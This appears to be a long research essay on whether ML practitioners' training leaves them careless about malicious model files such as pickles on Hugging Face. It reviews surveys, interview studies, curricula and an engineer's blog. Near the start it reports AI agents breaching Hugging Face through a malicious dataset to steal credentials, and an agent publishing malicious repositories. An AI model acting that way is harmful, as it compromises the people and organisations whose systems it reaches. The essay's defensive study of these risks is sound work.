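A busy researcher might argue that checking models before loading them isn't worth the time. If one repository in 650,000 is malicious and each check takes ten minutes, she would need roughly 110,000 hours to find one, which is more than fifty years of full-time work. Hardly any attack on a single computer would make her lose that much working time. On these numbers, she would be right to load models without inspecting them, and it would be unfair to call her careless.

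This is a good argument against reading every file by hand, but the rate it depends on doesn't fit her situation. Düzgün's scan seems to have looked for tampered templates and hidden data, so it would not have counted an ordinary malicious pickle or Python file. It also left out repositories that Hugging Face had already removed, such as the fake Llama model from two days earlier. Only 226,310 of the repositories contained GGUF files, so the rate among those was about one in 45,000.

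The risk is much lower than average for people who download only from Meta's or Google's own accounts, and higher for people who try "uncensored" models from new accounts. The risk can also change quickly, because an AI agent can now publish a series of malicious repositories in a day.

The time needed also varies by check. Looking at the account name takes about ten seconds. At a rate of one malicious repository in 45,000, an engineer would spend about 125 hours, or three working weeks, on this check for each malicious repository she encountered. Leaving the remote code flag off takes no time, unless the model needs it. Whether the account check is worth three weeks of work depends on what an attacker could reach from her computer.

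The code in the fake Llama model collected passwords and keys from the program's settings, along with any token for Kubernetes, a system for managing clusters of computers. The second fake model searched for the folders in which a server stores its models. At an AI laboratory, those folders might include unreleased weights. *Hugging Face Vulnerability Allows Remote Code Execution* (Underhill, 2026) lists cloud credentials and the keys for logging in to other machines among the things that a flaw in Transformers could have exposed.

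A break-in at Hugging Face in July suggests that one malicious file can let an attacker reach well beyond the system that processes it. eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack* reports that AI agents used a malicious dataset to run code in the company's data-processing system, then stole cloud credentials and moved across several internal clusters. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) adds that the company found no sign that public models had been tampered with.

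The researcher also counts only her own time in this calculation. If an attacker uses her credentials to enter a shared cluster, her colleagues and employer suffer most of the damage. The laboratory may therefore be wrong to accept a risk that is reasonable for her, and it has good reason to limit what her machine can reach instead of relying on her to be careful.

Very little is known about losses. JFrog found no stolen data from anyone except the agent. Pluto Security estimated that the main wallet in the Qwen2 campaign had received about $5,000, but the victims may have lost more than that in computing time and repairs. The company also saw nine machines, probably in one cluster, start mining at the same moment. The machines stopped after about six minutes, perhaps because an administrator had noticed. Losses from stolen passwords are even harder to estimate, because a victim may never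 connect a later break-in with a model she tried months before.

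## Surveys on degrees, experience and security knowledge

In *I Never Thought About Securing My Machine Learning Systems*, Boenisch, Battis and colleagues (2021) used an online survey to test whether ML practitioners' security awareness depends on education. The survey ran from July to October 2020, and the team advertised it on its institutions' websites and in machine learning groups on Reddit and LinkedIn. Of the 1,471 people who followed the link, 94 completed the survey. Removing 11 students left 83 practitioners.

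Participants were unpaid and learned from the introduction that the survey was about security. Those who finished it were therefore probably more interested in security than most of their colleagues, a possible bias that the team acknowledges.

### What the awareness score measures

To decide what to ask, the team ran a pilot in which 41 people at AI companies and 32 students described, in their own words, the threats and defences they knew. The team drew four attacks and 14 protective practices from the answers. In an inversion attack, an attacker queries a model to extract information about its training data. In an impersonation attack, the attacker imitates another person's data, for example to gain access to a system. Poisoning corrupts the training data, and evasion makes a small change to an input so that the model gets it wrong.

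The main survey briefly explained each attack and practice so that respondents could recognise it even if they did not know its name. For each one, they chose one of three answers: they did not know it, they knew it but had done nothing about it, or they had implemented it (for an attack, a defence against it).

The team combined the answers using factor analysis, a method for finding hidden quantities that could explain why some answers tend to rise and fall together. One such quantity explained 34% of the variation, and the team interpreted it as awareness. Answers about five of the practices were too weakly related to it, so the final score covers four attacks and nine practices.

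The lowest result was set to 0 and the highest to 1, so the scores compare respondents with one another and don't show how much any of them knew. Boenisch and colleagues describe awareness as relatively low, but the median score of 0.39 can't establish that, because a group of experts could have produced the same median. Better evidence is that 24% of respondents had never heard of any of the four attacks.

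### Degrees, years and building models

The team tested whether several characteristics were associated with a higher score. The p-values in the table, corrected for the number of tests, are the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no relation.

| Characteristic | Relation to the awareness score | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Highest degree | None found (chi-squared 0.89) | .827 |
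| Years of work with machine learning | Moderate (correlation 0.36) | .005 |
| Building models or tools, not only applying libraries | Builders scored higher | .018 |
| Size of company | None found (chi-squared 15.26) | .109 |
| How important the respondent considered security | None found (correlation 0.07) | .62 |

A correlation of 0.36 allows for many exceptions, since differences in experience account for only about 13% of the differences in how respondents ranked. The advantage of builders also had many exceptions, as a randomly chosen builder would outscore a randomly chosen non-builder about 66% of the time.

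Some of this may reflect people's jobs more than their knowledge. Respondents probably scored higher for having implemented a defence than for only knowing about it, and people who build models, or have worked with them for a decade, have had more chances to implement one.

Twenty-five respondents (30%) said they had learned about machine learning security in university courses, 61 (73.5%) through practice and 56 (67.5%) by teaching themselves. They could choose several answers, and the team could not separate the effect of any one way of learning. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) cites the survey when it names the lack of university training as a significant reason why practitioners struggle to assess their own systems. The survey supports the claim that few practitioners had such training, but not the claim that more of it would have helped.

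The survey also has some evidence about academic work, as distinct from degrees. Forty-eight respondents used machine learning in academic research and 38 in industry. The average score was slightly higher in industry, but the team did not test the difference because many people belonged to both groups. The respondent whose comment gave the paper its title had never thought about securing their systems, "mainly because they are research oriented rather than production oriented systems". NVIDIA's team suspected the same attitude behind the code on Kaggle, but this comment comes from only one person.

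### Almost everyone had a degree

Eighty of the 83 respondents (96%) had at least a bachelor's degree. Fifty-five had a master's as their highest degree, 13 a doctorate and 12 a bachelor's. Two had only finished school, and one chose "other". The survey therefore can't show whether graduates differ from people who learned machine learning without going to university, the comparison that matters most for the claim about academic training.

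Even among graduates, the survey could have missed a sizeable difference. By a rough calculation, a comparison of 12 people with 13 will reliably detect a difference only if the average member of one group scores higher than about 86% of the other group. A doctorate could make people noticeably more or less aware without this survey picking it up. (The published chi-squared value and p-value don't quite match, probably because the team left out the person who chose "other", but this doesn't affect the conclusion.)

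Some of the experience that respondents reported may have been academic, because the question covered any work with machine learning, even as a hobby. Someone who spent four years on a doctorate in the field would presumably have counted them. The results therefore don't necessarily show that people learn security from experience rather than at university.

### A doctorate in what?

Boenisch and colleagues asked for respondents' highest level of degree but not its subject. People with doctorates in astrophysics and in computer security would have given the same answer. If the subject affects scores and each level contains a similar mix of subjects, scores would look much the same at every level.

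Data scientists can be highly educated without having formal training in computer science. *Characterizing Data Scientists in the Real World* (Pereira, Cunha and Fernandes, 2024) reports a survey of 116 people who worked in data science in 2020. Of these, 94.8% had a bachelor's degree and 26.7% a doctorate, but 37.9% had no formal training in computer science. About 78% of those with such training rated themselves at least competent in deep learning, compared with 57% of those without it. In most other respects, background made little difference to how people worked, but the survey did not cover security.

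Many academics who write code learned to do so outside computer science courses. *Exploring Code Comprehension in Scientific Programming* (2025) surveyed research scientists, mostly professors. Of their 139 answers about where they had first learned to program, 31 were online articles and blogs, 29 were learning on the job, and only 23 were formal computer science courses.

A computer science degree doesn't guarantee any security training either. *Secure Software Development Education 2024 Survey* (Gerosa, Wheeler and Hendrick, 2024) cites a 2021 analysis of 24 leading computer science schools in the United States, only one of which required undergraduates to learn about security. A doctorate may not fill the gap. *I Don't Know Too Much About It* (2021), an interview study of 20 computer science students in Britain, notes that PhD students were unlikely to encounter the university's security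 courses except through teaching or their thesis. If that is common, there is little reason to expect people with doctorates to score higher.

### Attacks on the model, not on the computer

All four attacks belong to adversarial machine learning, broadly understood. None is arbitrary code execution, and this is the most serious limitation for the question of model files.

Of the 14 practices, "system security" comes closest to covering the safety of model files. The questionnaire explained it as running models on secure servers and protecting hardware such as graphics processors. "Access control" means giving everything that interacts with a model only the access it needs, which could limit the damage from malicious code. "Data provenance" requires people to know where their training data came from, but it doesn't mention downloaded models. No item covers pickle, safe file formats or checking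 a model before loading it.

System security was also one of the five practices that the team dropped from the score. Respondents who knew about poisoning and evasion were evidently not much more likely than others to know about or practise system security. This is only weak evidence that the two kinds of knowledge are separate, because the team also dropped adversarial training (training a model on manipulated inputs to make it more robust), which is certainly part of machine learning security.

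The survey provides useful evidence about who knows the research on adversarial machine learning, but almost none about who treats a model file as code.

### Whether a course changes how people see threats

For *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) surveyed 139 practitioners, recruited mostly through personal contacts and online communities. They asked whether each had taken a lecture or intensive course in machine learning, security or adversarial machine learning. Forty had taken one in adversarial machine learning.

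Respondents read short descriptions of five attacks, without their names, and rated how relevant each was to their work. The attacks were poisoning, evasion, backdoors (a hidden pattern that triggers a chosen output), membership inference (finding out whether a model's training data included a particular record) and model stealing (copying a model by sending it queries). The team added an invented threat, in which altered training data deletes a model that nobody has trained yet, to check whether people would worry about any threat they were shown.

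| Threat | Average rating, course taken (40 people) | Average rating, no course (99 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | 2.88 | 2.17 |
| Evasion | 2.65 | 1.73 |
| Backdoors | 2.38 | 1.51 |
| Membership inference | 2.40 | 1.42 |
| Model stealing | 2.35 | 1.44 |
| Invented threat | 0.52 | 0.15 |

People who had taken a course rated all five real attacks as more relevant than people who hadn't (p ≤ .02 for each). The difference for the invented threat could be due to chance (p = .33), so the course-takers don't seem to have been more worried about threats in general.

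However, the averages probably reflect how well people understood the threats as well as how concerned they were. Ratings ran from "irrelevant" to "very relevant" on a four-point scale, but the answers about the invented threat vary too much for an average that low on such a scale. The figures make sense only if the team counted some answers as negative numbers, presumably "I don't know" and "I don't understand". People who had taken a course may therefore have higher averages partly because more of them understood the descriptions. That would still be a benefit of knowledge, but it is different from taking threats more seriously.

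Grosse and colleagues also acknowledge that worrying about an attack could lead people to take a course on it, rather than the course causing the worry. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) also surveys education and concern, but its 12 participants are too few to show which causes which.

Respondents who had taken a course worked for organisations with slightly more safeguards, such as security testing or incident response plans (3.45 on average, compared with 2.72). The paper gives a p-value of .0024 for this difference in the main text but .05 in the appendix, so the strength of the evidence is unclear. The difference might also arise because employers that take security seriously both adopt safeguards and send staff on courses. Respondents who had taken a course did not rate their own risk of an attack in the coming year significantly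 higher than other respondents did.

People's level of degree predicted neither whether they had experienced an attack (p = .17) nor how likely they thought one was (p = .42). This agrees with Boenisch and colleagues, but neither survey recorded the subject of the degree. Grosse and colleagues found no difference in concern between technical and non-technical roles. They therefore could not confirm the advantage of builders, although they divided the roles differently.

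Before mentioning any attack, they asked people to name their most pressing security challenges. The answers included 35 mentions of ordinary computer security, such as access control or flaws in open-source software, and only 21 of adversarial machine learning. One respondent, asked about past attacks, wrote that "we got hit by crypto-miners pretty hard". The fake Qwen2 models of 2026 were also meant to mine cryptocurrency, but this respondent did not say how the miners got in. Practitioners evidently think about threats to their computers, so a survey limited to adversarial machine learning will miss much of what they know.

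*Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) suggests that practitioners may worry little about adversarial attacks because outsiders rarely have access to their models, so low concern isn't necessarily a sign of ignorance. Limited access is a sensible reason not to worry much about model stealing, but it doesn't protect against malicious model files, which practitioners download into their own systems.

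### Experience and field in newer surveys

Gerosa and colleagues surveyed 398 people involved in software development in March and April 2024, which allows a rough comparison between data scientists and other programmers. The survey counted people who called themselves "somewhat familiar" with secure software development as unfamiliar. By that measure, 36% of those in data science roles were unfamiliar with it, compared with 27% of software developers and 16% of security staff. Seventy-three percent of those in data science roles named a lack of security awareness and training as a major challenge in their organisation, compared with 50% of all respondents.

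These figures suggest that data scientists know somewhat less about security than other programmers, but they concern people's current jobs, not their education. Secure software development is also a broad subject, and someone could be familiar with it without knowing that a model file can run code.

Experience made a large difference in the first few years and much less after that. Among people with less than a year in software development, 75% were unfamiliar with the subject, compared with 32% after three to five years and 20% after more than 20 years. Most of Boenisch's respondents had worked with machine learning for only one to three years, so if the same pattern holds among them, the correlation with experience may mainly reflect what people learn early in their careers.

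All of these surveys rely on people to judge their own knowledge. Gerosa and colleagues mention a 2022 survey in which 89% of developers said they had received sufficient training in secure coding, but most then admitted they were unfamiliar with common vulnerabilities.

No survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to compare how computer scientists, statisticians and people from other fields load models. *Tab, Tab, Bug* (2026) did record respondents' fields in its survey of 269 users of programming tools that suggest the next code edit. Of these users, 42.4% worked in computer science or software engineering, 32.7% in security and 16% in AI or data science. A security background was only weakly associated with reviewing the suggestions more often. The paper gives no separate result for respondents in AI or data science.

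It also asked whether people had seen the tool suggest sensitive test data, such as passwords, for use in a finished product. The published percentages imply that about 28% of the security specialists had never seen this, compared with 42% of the others. The gap by experience was larger. About 62% of those with up to three years of experience had never seen it, compared with 24% of everyone else. The paper concludes that people need both security training and experience to spot such problems reliably. That is plausible, but the survey didn't test whether respondents could spot them, and some of those who had never seen such a suggestion may never have been given one.

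*From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) observed fifteen software engineers as they completed programming tasks with AI assistants. Only two noticed security problems that the instructions had not mentioned. These two differed in seniority, and only one had started their career before AI assistants became common. The study found that years of experience did not predict who would notice, and attributed the difference to specific security knowledge and a habit of raising security when instructing the assistant. With only two engineers noticing problems, the study could easily have missed an effect of experience.

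## Interviews on why practitioners leave security to others

Surveys rarely explain why practitioners haven't heard of a threat, or why those who have don't act on it, but in three interview studies practitioners gave their own reasons. The interviews were about adversarial machine learning and included no questions about opening model files. They are still useful because how a company divides responsibility for security also affects who would notice a dangerous file.

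Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023) interviewed 21 data scientists and data engineers, recruited through the freelancing site Upwork, for *Security is not my field, I’m a stats guy*. The title quotes one of the participants. Eleven had a bachelor's as their highest degree, eight a master's and two a doctorate. The job offer didn't mention security, and the interviewers raised the subject only after participants had described their training and their current project.

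Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning*, interviewed 15 people at European companies with fewer than 200 employees. Nine of the 14 who filled in a questionnaire had a doctorate. Each participant drew their machine learning system on a digital whiteboard and discussed where an attack could start. They then read descriptions of evasion, poisoning and membership inference and added any that seemed relevant, in another colour. (The team dates the interviews to 2019 but also mentions that the pandemic forced it to work remotely, so the year is probably a slip.)

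*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020) is a Microsoft study of 28 organisations. At each one, the team interviewed the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for securing the infrastructure, who were sometimes the same person. Ten of the organisations worked in cybersecurity, so the interviewees probably knew more about security than most practitioners.

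### What practitioners had a reason to learn

Nearly half of Mink's participants did not know about adversarial machine learning, and only one had implemented a defence against it. Machine learning changes quickly, and people mostly learned what a project, an employer or a degree required, which hardly ever included attacks on models. Company training covered passwords, phishing and access to data. One participant had earned security certificates mainly to convince large clients.

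Three participants had come across the subject during a master's degree. Two had taken courses that consisted largely of reading research papers, and none of the three could describe a specific defence. Others had heard of the attacks by chance, from a podcast or a blog. Colleagues were an important source of new knowledge, but only one participant worked with specialists in the security of machine learning. Another worked at a company that encouraged lunchtime talks on unfamiliar topics, but said nobody had ever given one about security.

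Some participants saw no connection between the subjects at all. One said, "I consider computer science and cybersecurity completely separate fields".

Only some of these reasons would also explain carelessness with model files. Participants said that research papers were hard to apply, that they knew of no ready-made tools and that defences could make a model less accurate, which a bank would not accept. None of this applies to safetensors, which is easy to use and stores the same weights. The lack of exposure is more relevant. Phishing training teaches people to distrust emailed files from strangers, but an engineer may not apply that lesson when downloading a model with a line of Python.

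### Whose job is it?

When Mink and colleagues asked who should protect the models, several participants named someone else. One said "It's not my problem, actually" and assigned the job to a security programmer. Others named the IT staff, the web developers or the owner of the company. The person who named the owner had also removed private information from a dataset without being asked, so people who think someone else is responsible may still take precautions.

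A manager who built models for a bank gave the clearest example of misplaced reliance on a security team. The manager was not very worried about attacks because the security team would be the "first line of defense", but also called that team "relatively isolated" and had never worked on a project with it. Mink and colleagues point out that ordinary security measures would not stop a dishonest client from extracting data just by querying the model.

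Four of the 15 people in Bieringer's study also assigned responsibility for attacks on the model to others, such as other teams or the client, but Bieringer and colleagues found no such tendency for ordinary computer security. Participants took it as given that ordinary threats exist, and all 13 who mentioned any defence named at least one conventional measure, such as encryption, passwords or running programs in isolation.

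This is the best evidence against applying the interview findings to model files. Bieringer and colleagues count malicious code execution as ordinary security, so their participants might have accepted responsibility for it once they recognised it. But the participants worked at small companies, some with fewer than ten employees, which may have had no security team. Eight of the 15 were managers, who can less easily say security is somebody else's job.

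Siva Kumar and colleagues interviewed 28 organisations and found that many security analysts expected the algorithms in Keras, TensorFlow and PyTorch to already be secure against adversarial attacks. The team suggests that analysts were used to ordinary software and assumed that companies such as Google and Facebook had tested their libraries thoroughly. Organisations that rented machine learning as a service likewise expected the provider to make it robust. All 28 organisations said the security of their AI systems mattered, but only six were ready to assign staff to deal with adversarial attacks.

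The providers leave much of the responsibility to users, as PyTorch does in its security policy. Digregorio and colleagues found that PyTorch Hub runs Python code from repositories without doing any checks itself, while TensorFlow Hub and Keras Hub rely on the file format instead of scanning uploads. An engineer may therefore rely on the security team, which relies on the makers of the framework, who rely on the engineer. No study has documented this whole chain of reliance within a single company, but each part appears in the interviews or in the providers' policies.

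### Where people expected an attack to start

One participant in Bieringer's study, P11, marked outside code as a possible route for an attack. After reading about backdoors, P11 wrote "backdoor" on the drawing with an arrow to the Python modules, and explained that the company would have to use "python modules that are somewhat wicked or have a backdoor". Another participant mentioned the need to check libraries but did not name a specific attack.

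None of the interviewees seems to have drawn loading an outside model as a way for an attacker to get in. The researchers' list of topics in the drawings includes attacks through libraries but not downloaded models. Some of the interviewees' companies may have trained all their models themselves, which would make the omission reasonable.

Bieringer and colleagues treat P11's answer as a confusion, because they had meant a hidden pattern in a neural network and P11 was thinking of malicious software. They found several similar confusions. One person thought fooling a classifier would require knowing "which keys we use", although an attacker can often fool one just by changing the input. Another thought someone poisoning the training data would have to break into Google's cloud, although the poisoned data could come from an ordinary user.

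The participants who gave those two answers underestimated the attacker, but P11 did not, because a malicious Python module can change a model, as the Trail of Bits payload did. Strictly separating the two kinds of security may even make a malicious model file harder to notice, since it is an ordinary attack on the computer that arrives as part of the machine learning work.

The organisations in the Microsoft study also had other dangers in mind. Siva Kumar and colleagues showed them a list of 11 attacks and asked which would affect them most:

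| Attack | Times chosen |
|---|---|
| Poisoning | 10 |
| Model stealing | 6 |
| Model inversion | 4 |
| Backdoored model | 4 |
| Membership inference | 3 |
| Adversarial examples (evasion) | 2 |
| Attack on the machine learning supply chain | 0 |
| Flaws in software dependencies | 0 |
| Three other attacks | 0 |

The two zeros for the supply chain and software dependencies (the outside models and code that a product relies on) don't prove indifference, because each organisation could pick only one attack, although the published counts add up to 29. The same research paper was also the example for both a supply-chain attack and a backdoored model, so anyone worried about tampered models could have chosen either.

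One security analyst dismissed adversarial attacks as futuristic and said, "Our top threat vector is spearphishing and malware on the box". A malicious pickle is a form of such malware, so the analyst was already worried about the harm it can do and would only have needed to learn that malware can arrive inside a model.

### A gap between two teams

Together, the interviews suggest how a dangerous file could get past competent people who are doing their jobs as they understand them. For example, a data scientist at a bank might download a pickle file from an unfamiliar account, assuming that the security team would have blocked it if it were dangerous. The security team might check email attachments and the software packages in the bank's products, but not know that she downloads models or that some of them can run code.

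Leaving security to specialists is often sensible, but it works less well for models than for email. Few employees know how a malicious attachment works, and they don't need to, because the security team controls the mail server and can filter what arrives. A data scientist, however, can download and open a model from a notebook without involving anyone else.

The evidence for this explanation is much better for practitioners than for security staff. Practitioners told Mink and colleagues directly that they left security to others and had little contact with the security team. But none of the three studies asked security staff whether a model file can run code. Siva Kumar and colleagues found that analysts trusted frameworks too much when it came to adversarial attacks, but it is only a guess that they would also trust a loading function too much. The few security specialists in the Milan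 survey seemed warier than other respondents, but all of them had loaded or shared models themselves.

A security team could also know about pickle and still fail to act because nobody tells it which models the data scientists use. Mink's interviews fit this explanation better, since participants described being isolated from the security team but did not complain that it was ignorant.

Mink and colleagues looked for the range of obstacles and deliberately didn't measure how often each occurred, so the interviews can't show how common either problem is. They also recruited through a freelancing site, and some participants were students or between jobs and may know less than permanent staff about what a security team does. They excluded threats not specific to machine learning, which rules out most questions about running malicious code.

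The interviews are also old. All three teams finished by August 2023, more than a year before PyTorch made weights-only loading the default and about three years before the attacks of 2026. Security teams may have learned a lot about model files since then. Practitioners may also have more reason to rely on others, because the default now protects them in many cases. Some of Mink's participants had wanted protection built into popular packages and said they would look for it.

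### Interviews about outside models

The interview study most relevant to model files is *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023), in which Jiang, Synovic and colleagues asked 12 Hugging Face users how they chose models made by others and what problems they had. All were experienced, having each published between four and 2,500 models on the hub.

Ten of the 12 practitioners interviewed complained about missing information, and nine about models that performed worse than their publishers claimed. Only three raised security or privacy. One of them didn't want to send confidential data to Hugging Face's servers, one worried about models trained with malicious intent, and one said that missing training records made it hard to know what had produced a model. None of the published remarks is about code that runs when a model loads.

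Participants liked Hugging Face because its models were easy to use; one called them "plug and play". Some did not think it worth spending much time understanding the scripts that came with models on GitHub. Most treated popularity as a sign that the community trusted a model, a habit that the attacker behind the fake Privacy Filter later exploited. Many also preferred models from large technology companies. This is a better precaution, but Jiang and colleagues found that only 199 of 6,243 organisations on the hub (3.2%) had verified their identity.

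Seven of these 12 users worked for small organisations, and they seem to have relied more on other users and well-known publishers than on a security team. Trust in strangers' judgement may therefore be as much a reason for leaving security to others as the division between teams, at least in small companies.

In September 2025, ten practitioners from eight companies met for a day to discuss the security of third-party software. *S3C2 Summit 2025-09* (Rahman, Acar and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers made most decisions about which components to use, and that security teams stepped in only when a scanning tool flagged a possible problem. The main tool was Dependabot, which looks for known flaws in the packages a project lists. A model that a script downloads would not normally be on that list.

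The organisers asked whether companies had a process for choosing safe outside models. Participants found the choice hard. They relied on company agreements, internal checks and legal approval, and considered where their data would be stored. Most of these measures suit a model that a company rents over the internet, but a company can't tell from a supplier's contract whether a downloaded file contains a pickle.

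Rahman and colleagues call the idea of treating models as part of the software supply chain a significant new insight of the meeting, although the organisers had held similar meetings since 2022. This supports the suspicion that security teams were slow to think of models as something to check. But the meeting was a discussion among a few people, and the proposals were mostly about recording where models and their training data came from, not about code execution.

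*Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025), an interview study with 15 participants from the AI industry, points to suppliers as another weak point. Some participants could not assure clients that their AI systems were secure because their own suppliers had given them no such assurance. They were aware of this problem but could not fix it themselves.

Public warnings don't reliably stop developers from using vulnerable models. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) reports more than 21,000 references to such models in over 5,000 code repositories, despite public security advisories. The count doesn't show whether the developers missed the advisories, judged the risk acceptable or expected someone else to respond.

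No interview study from 2025 or 2026 appears to ask ML practitioners how they decide whether a downloaded model is safe to open. The Microsoft team's method would suit this question. Researchers could separately interview a model builder and a security specialist at the same company, and ask each who checks a model before anyone loads it. If each named the other, that would be direct evidence of the gap.

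## Whether academic training is the cause

Boenisch and colleagues found no relation between ML practitioners' level of degree and their awareness of attacks, but almost everyone in their survey had a degree. The suspicion that academic training makes people careless with model files therefore needs testing in other ways. Written out in steps, the argument is:

1. Research training rewards results and treats code as disposable.
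2. It teaches little about attackers.
3. Habits that people form in research stay with them at work.
4. People with this training are therefore less alert to the danger that a model file can run code.

"Less alert" also implies a comparison with another group. If programmers with no research training are just as inattentive, the training can't be making the difference.

### Code that nobody expects to keep

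In *What's with ML software and pickles?*, a post on his blog Made of Bugs, the engineer Nelson Elhage explains why researchers treat code as disposable. He used to feel horror, and some disdain, whenever he came across pickle in machine learning software. He knew the danger, having published one of the first public accounts of an attack on a pickle-based program more than a decade earlier. After going to work in machine learning, he still dislikes pickle but no longer thinks that ignorance or laziness explains its popularity.

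His explanation starts with the purpose of research, which is to produce knowledge. Research teams write programs only as a means to that end. They can't tell in advance which ideas will work, so they try many quickly and expect most to fail. They throw away the code for the failures, and often the code for the successes too, once the paper is finished.

Conferences reinforce these priorities. Rani and Rossow describe how leading security conferences award badges to authors whose code is available, works and reproduces the paper's results. The criteria do not include whether the code is secure.

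Other people copy research code even when the researchers who wrote it consider it disposable. Of the GitHub repositories that Rani and Rossow examined, 71.1% had at least one fork, a copy that someone makes to use or change the code. To identify which version of some software a server is running, one of the programs inserts the server's address into an operating system command. This was harmless in the original experiment because the researchers trusted the addresses. If someone reused the code in a public scanning service, a stranger could enter a command in place of an address.

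*Evaluating Software Supply Chain Security in Research Software* (Beyer, 2025) rated 3,248 research software projects with OpenSSF Scorecard, which checks for good security practices. The average score was poor, at 3.5 out of 10, but an average for research software alone doesn't show whether other software does any better.

### Saving a hundred experimental models

Elhage illustrates his argument with an imaginary researcher who tries out a new model architecture. She can vary the number of layers, their size and the activation function (a simple calculation that follows a layer). Most parts are standard, but some are her own code. She has to save each variant so she can send it to a computing cluster, resume its training after a crash and load the finished model for tests.

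A researcher could design a file format for describing her models, perhaps in JSON, and write code that turns each description into a model, but every new idea might then require changes to both the format and the code. Or she can build the model in Python and pickle the whole object, which takes no planning and works as well for her own code as for standard layers. She then writes a script that tries every combination of settings and submits the jobs to run unattended.

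These pickle files depend on the code that produced them, so if she reorganises her program next week, last week's models may no longer load. She mostly doesn't care, since few of them were interesting, and for those she can go back to the older version of her code.

If the project succeeds, she has a reason to tidy up. She puts the settings into a small configuration object and writes a function that builds a model from it. But she still pickles the configuration, and pickle allows her to store functions among the settings. She soon does this to try an unusual activation function, and later to replace whole parts of the model, so her configuration file is again close to a program, this time deliberately.

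Elhage calls all this "basically fine", if distasteful and risky, as long as the files stay within trusted, internal research. That seems fair for a small group. Anyone who can put a malicious pickle in a researcher's folder can probably edit her Python scripts too, so a safer format would add little protection. But trust is harder to justify in a large organisation such as ByteDance, where an intern disrupted model training.

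The safer tools can also suit a researcher badly. Safetensors stores named arrays, but Elhage notes that researchers often want nested structures or notes about the experiment in the same file. If she saves her models as whole Python objects, PyTorch's weights-only loading, which was still off by default when he wrote, would reject them. She would have to turn it off to open her own work, and she would be right to do so. After a year of doing this every day, she may not find it unusual to use the same setting on a stranger's file.

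### From one's own files to other people's

Elhage's main reservation is that researchers who routinely pickle their experiments start using pickle for everything, including jobs for which it is much more dangerous, and that this habit spreads to shared tools. His example is PyTorch, which saves models with pickle although most users only need to store arrays, text, lists and dictionaries.

Elhage's account is one engineer's testimony. NVIDIA's team had a similar worry about the habits it saw on Kaggle, but neither Elhage nor NVIDIA tracked whether people kept these habits after moving from a research group to a product team.

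Whether academic training is the cause also depends on how the habit spreads. If doctoral graduates bring it into companies, they should be less careful than their new colleagues. If it spreads through PyTorch's file format, self-taught programmers who install PyTorch are exposed to it in the same way, and education makes no difference. Elhage describes both routes, but his concrete example is a tool.

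His own career is mild evidence against blaming education. He spent years as an engineer who thought pickle had no valid use, and he came to see it as reasonable after his job changed. But he is only one person, and someone can understand why colleagues use pickle and still be careful with strangers' files.

In 2022 Nova DasSarma, then responsible for computer security at the AI company Anthropic, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that academics have a culture that will be "quite difficult to change". The interviewer had asked about the custom of openly sharing results and models, which worried them both because powerful models might spread too widely. The remark isn't evidence that researchers keep their habits for handling downloaded files, because someone who believes in publishing everything can still refuse to open a pickle file from a stranger.

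### What degree programmes teach about attackers

Computer science has no standard syllabus, but the professional bodies ACM, the IEEE Computer Society and AAAI have joint guidelines on what undergraduates should learn. The guidelines, *Computer Science Curricula 2023* (Kumar, Raj et al., 2024), list the topics that every graduate must know and estimate that these need 270 hours of teaching.

Six of those hours, or about 2%, are for security alone. CS2023's *Security (SEC)* chapter also relies on about 28 hours from other subjects, including eight hours of mathematics that support cryptography. The required secure coding topics include attacks that insert commands into a database query, attacks through web pages, memory errors and checking a program's input. Unsafe deserialization is not on the list, though a lecturer could cover it under "common vulnerabilities and weaknesses".

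The guidelines recommend the secure use of third-party components, the topic closest to downloaded models, only for more in-depth study. They also recommend the security risks of building machine learning systems only for more in-depth study, and give bias and copyright violation as examples of those risks.

The *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* chapter allots four required hours to machine learning. Students learn to prepare data, avoid overfitting (fitting a model too closely to its training examples), evaluate a model and consider the ethics of using it. The topics do not include saving and loading models, so a student could meet every requirement without hearing that a model file can run code.

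Universities may teach more or less than this. In *Mapping AI Programs in the U.S.*, Muzny, Ithier and colleagues (2026) found no record of a university that had applied the guidelines as a whole. Scaled to a 120-credit degree, the 66 undergraduate AI majors they compared required an average of 19.3 credits of computer science outside AI, with a range of 3 to 39. Three credits is roughly one course, which leaves little room for security.

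More than a third of the majors required a course on AI ethics. Muzny and colleagues sorted AI courses into types such as robotics and deep learning but had no separate type for security, so their results don't show how many students have to study it. Older European figures don't show this either. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) reports that AI ethics made up 14% of the curriculum in specialised AI programmes in the European Union, but it counts security as part of ethics, along with safety, accountability and explainability.

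The argument is mainly about people who trained as researchers, and there is even less evidence about their courses. Thirteen of the studies reviewed in *A Systematic Mapping Study on Teaching of Security Concepts in Programming Courses* (2024) concern undergraduate computer science, and only four concern master's or doctoral programmes.

*An Experience Report on Teaching Students to Evaluate AI Agent Skills* (2026) cites a study in which computer science undergraduates showed signs of a security mindset although they had taken no security courses. It also concludes from earlier research that students tend to trust other people's code and can overestimate their own security awareness. Of these last two findings, the trust in other people's code is more worrying for model files.

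None of these sources covers the code that students copy when they first load a model, though that code may influence them more than a lecture on attackers. Some popular instructions have taught unsafe methods, including Python's tutorial in 2013 and loading instructions from Apple and Microsoft. Researchers could measure how common this is in teaching by collecting the notebooks from the most popular machine learning courses and counting the lines that open someone else's file with the protection off.

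The claim that a degree can leave out this danger is therefore well supported, at least for undergraduates. It is a weaker explanation of why ML practitioners in particular would be careless, because the same guidelines apply to students who go on to build websites or games.

### Programmers who store passwords in plain text

The best evidence on other programmers comes from a series of experiments on storing passwords. A website should store a hash of each user's password rather than the password itself. A hash is the result of a calculation that is very hard to reverse, so a thief who copies the database can't simply read the passwords.

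For *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong* (2017), Naiakshina, Herzog and colleagues asked 20 computer science students to write the registration code for a social network. They told half the students to store passwords securely and told the others that the study was about the usability of Java frameworks. All ten in the second group stored passwords in plain text. Some participants understood security well but did not apply what they knew, while others wrote secure code despite knowing very little about security.

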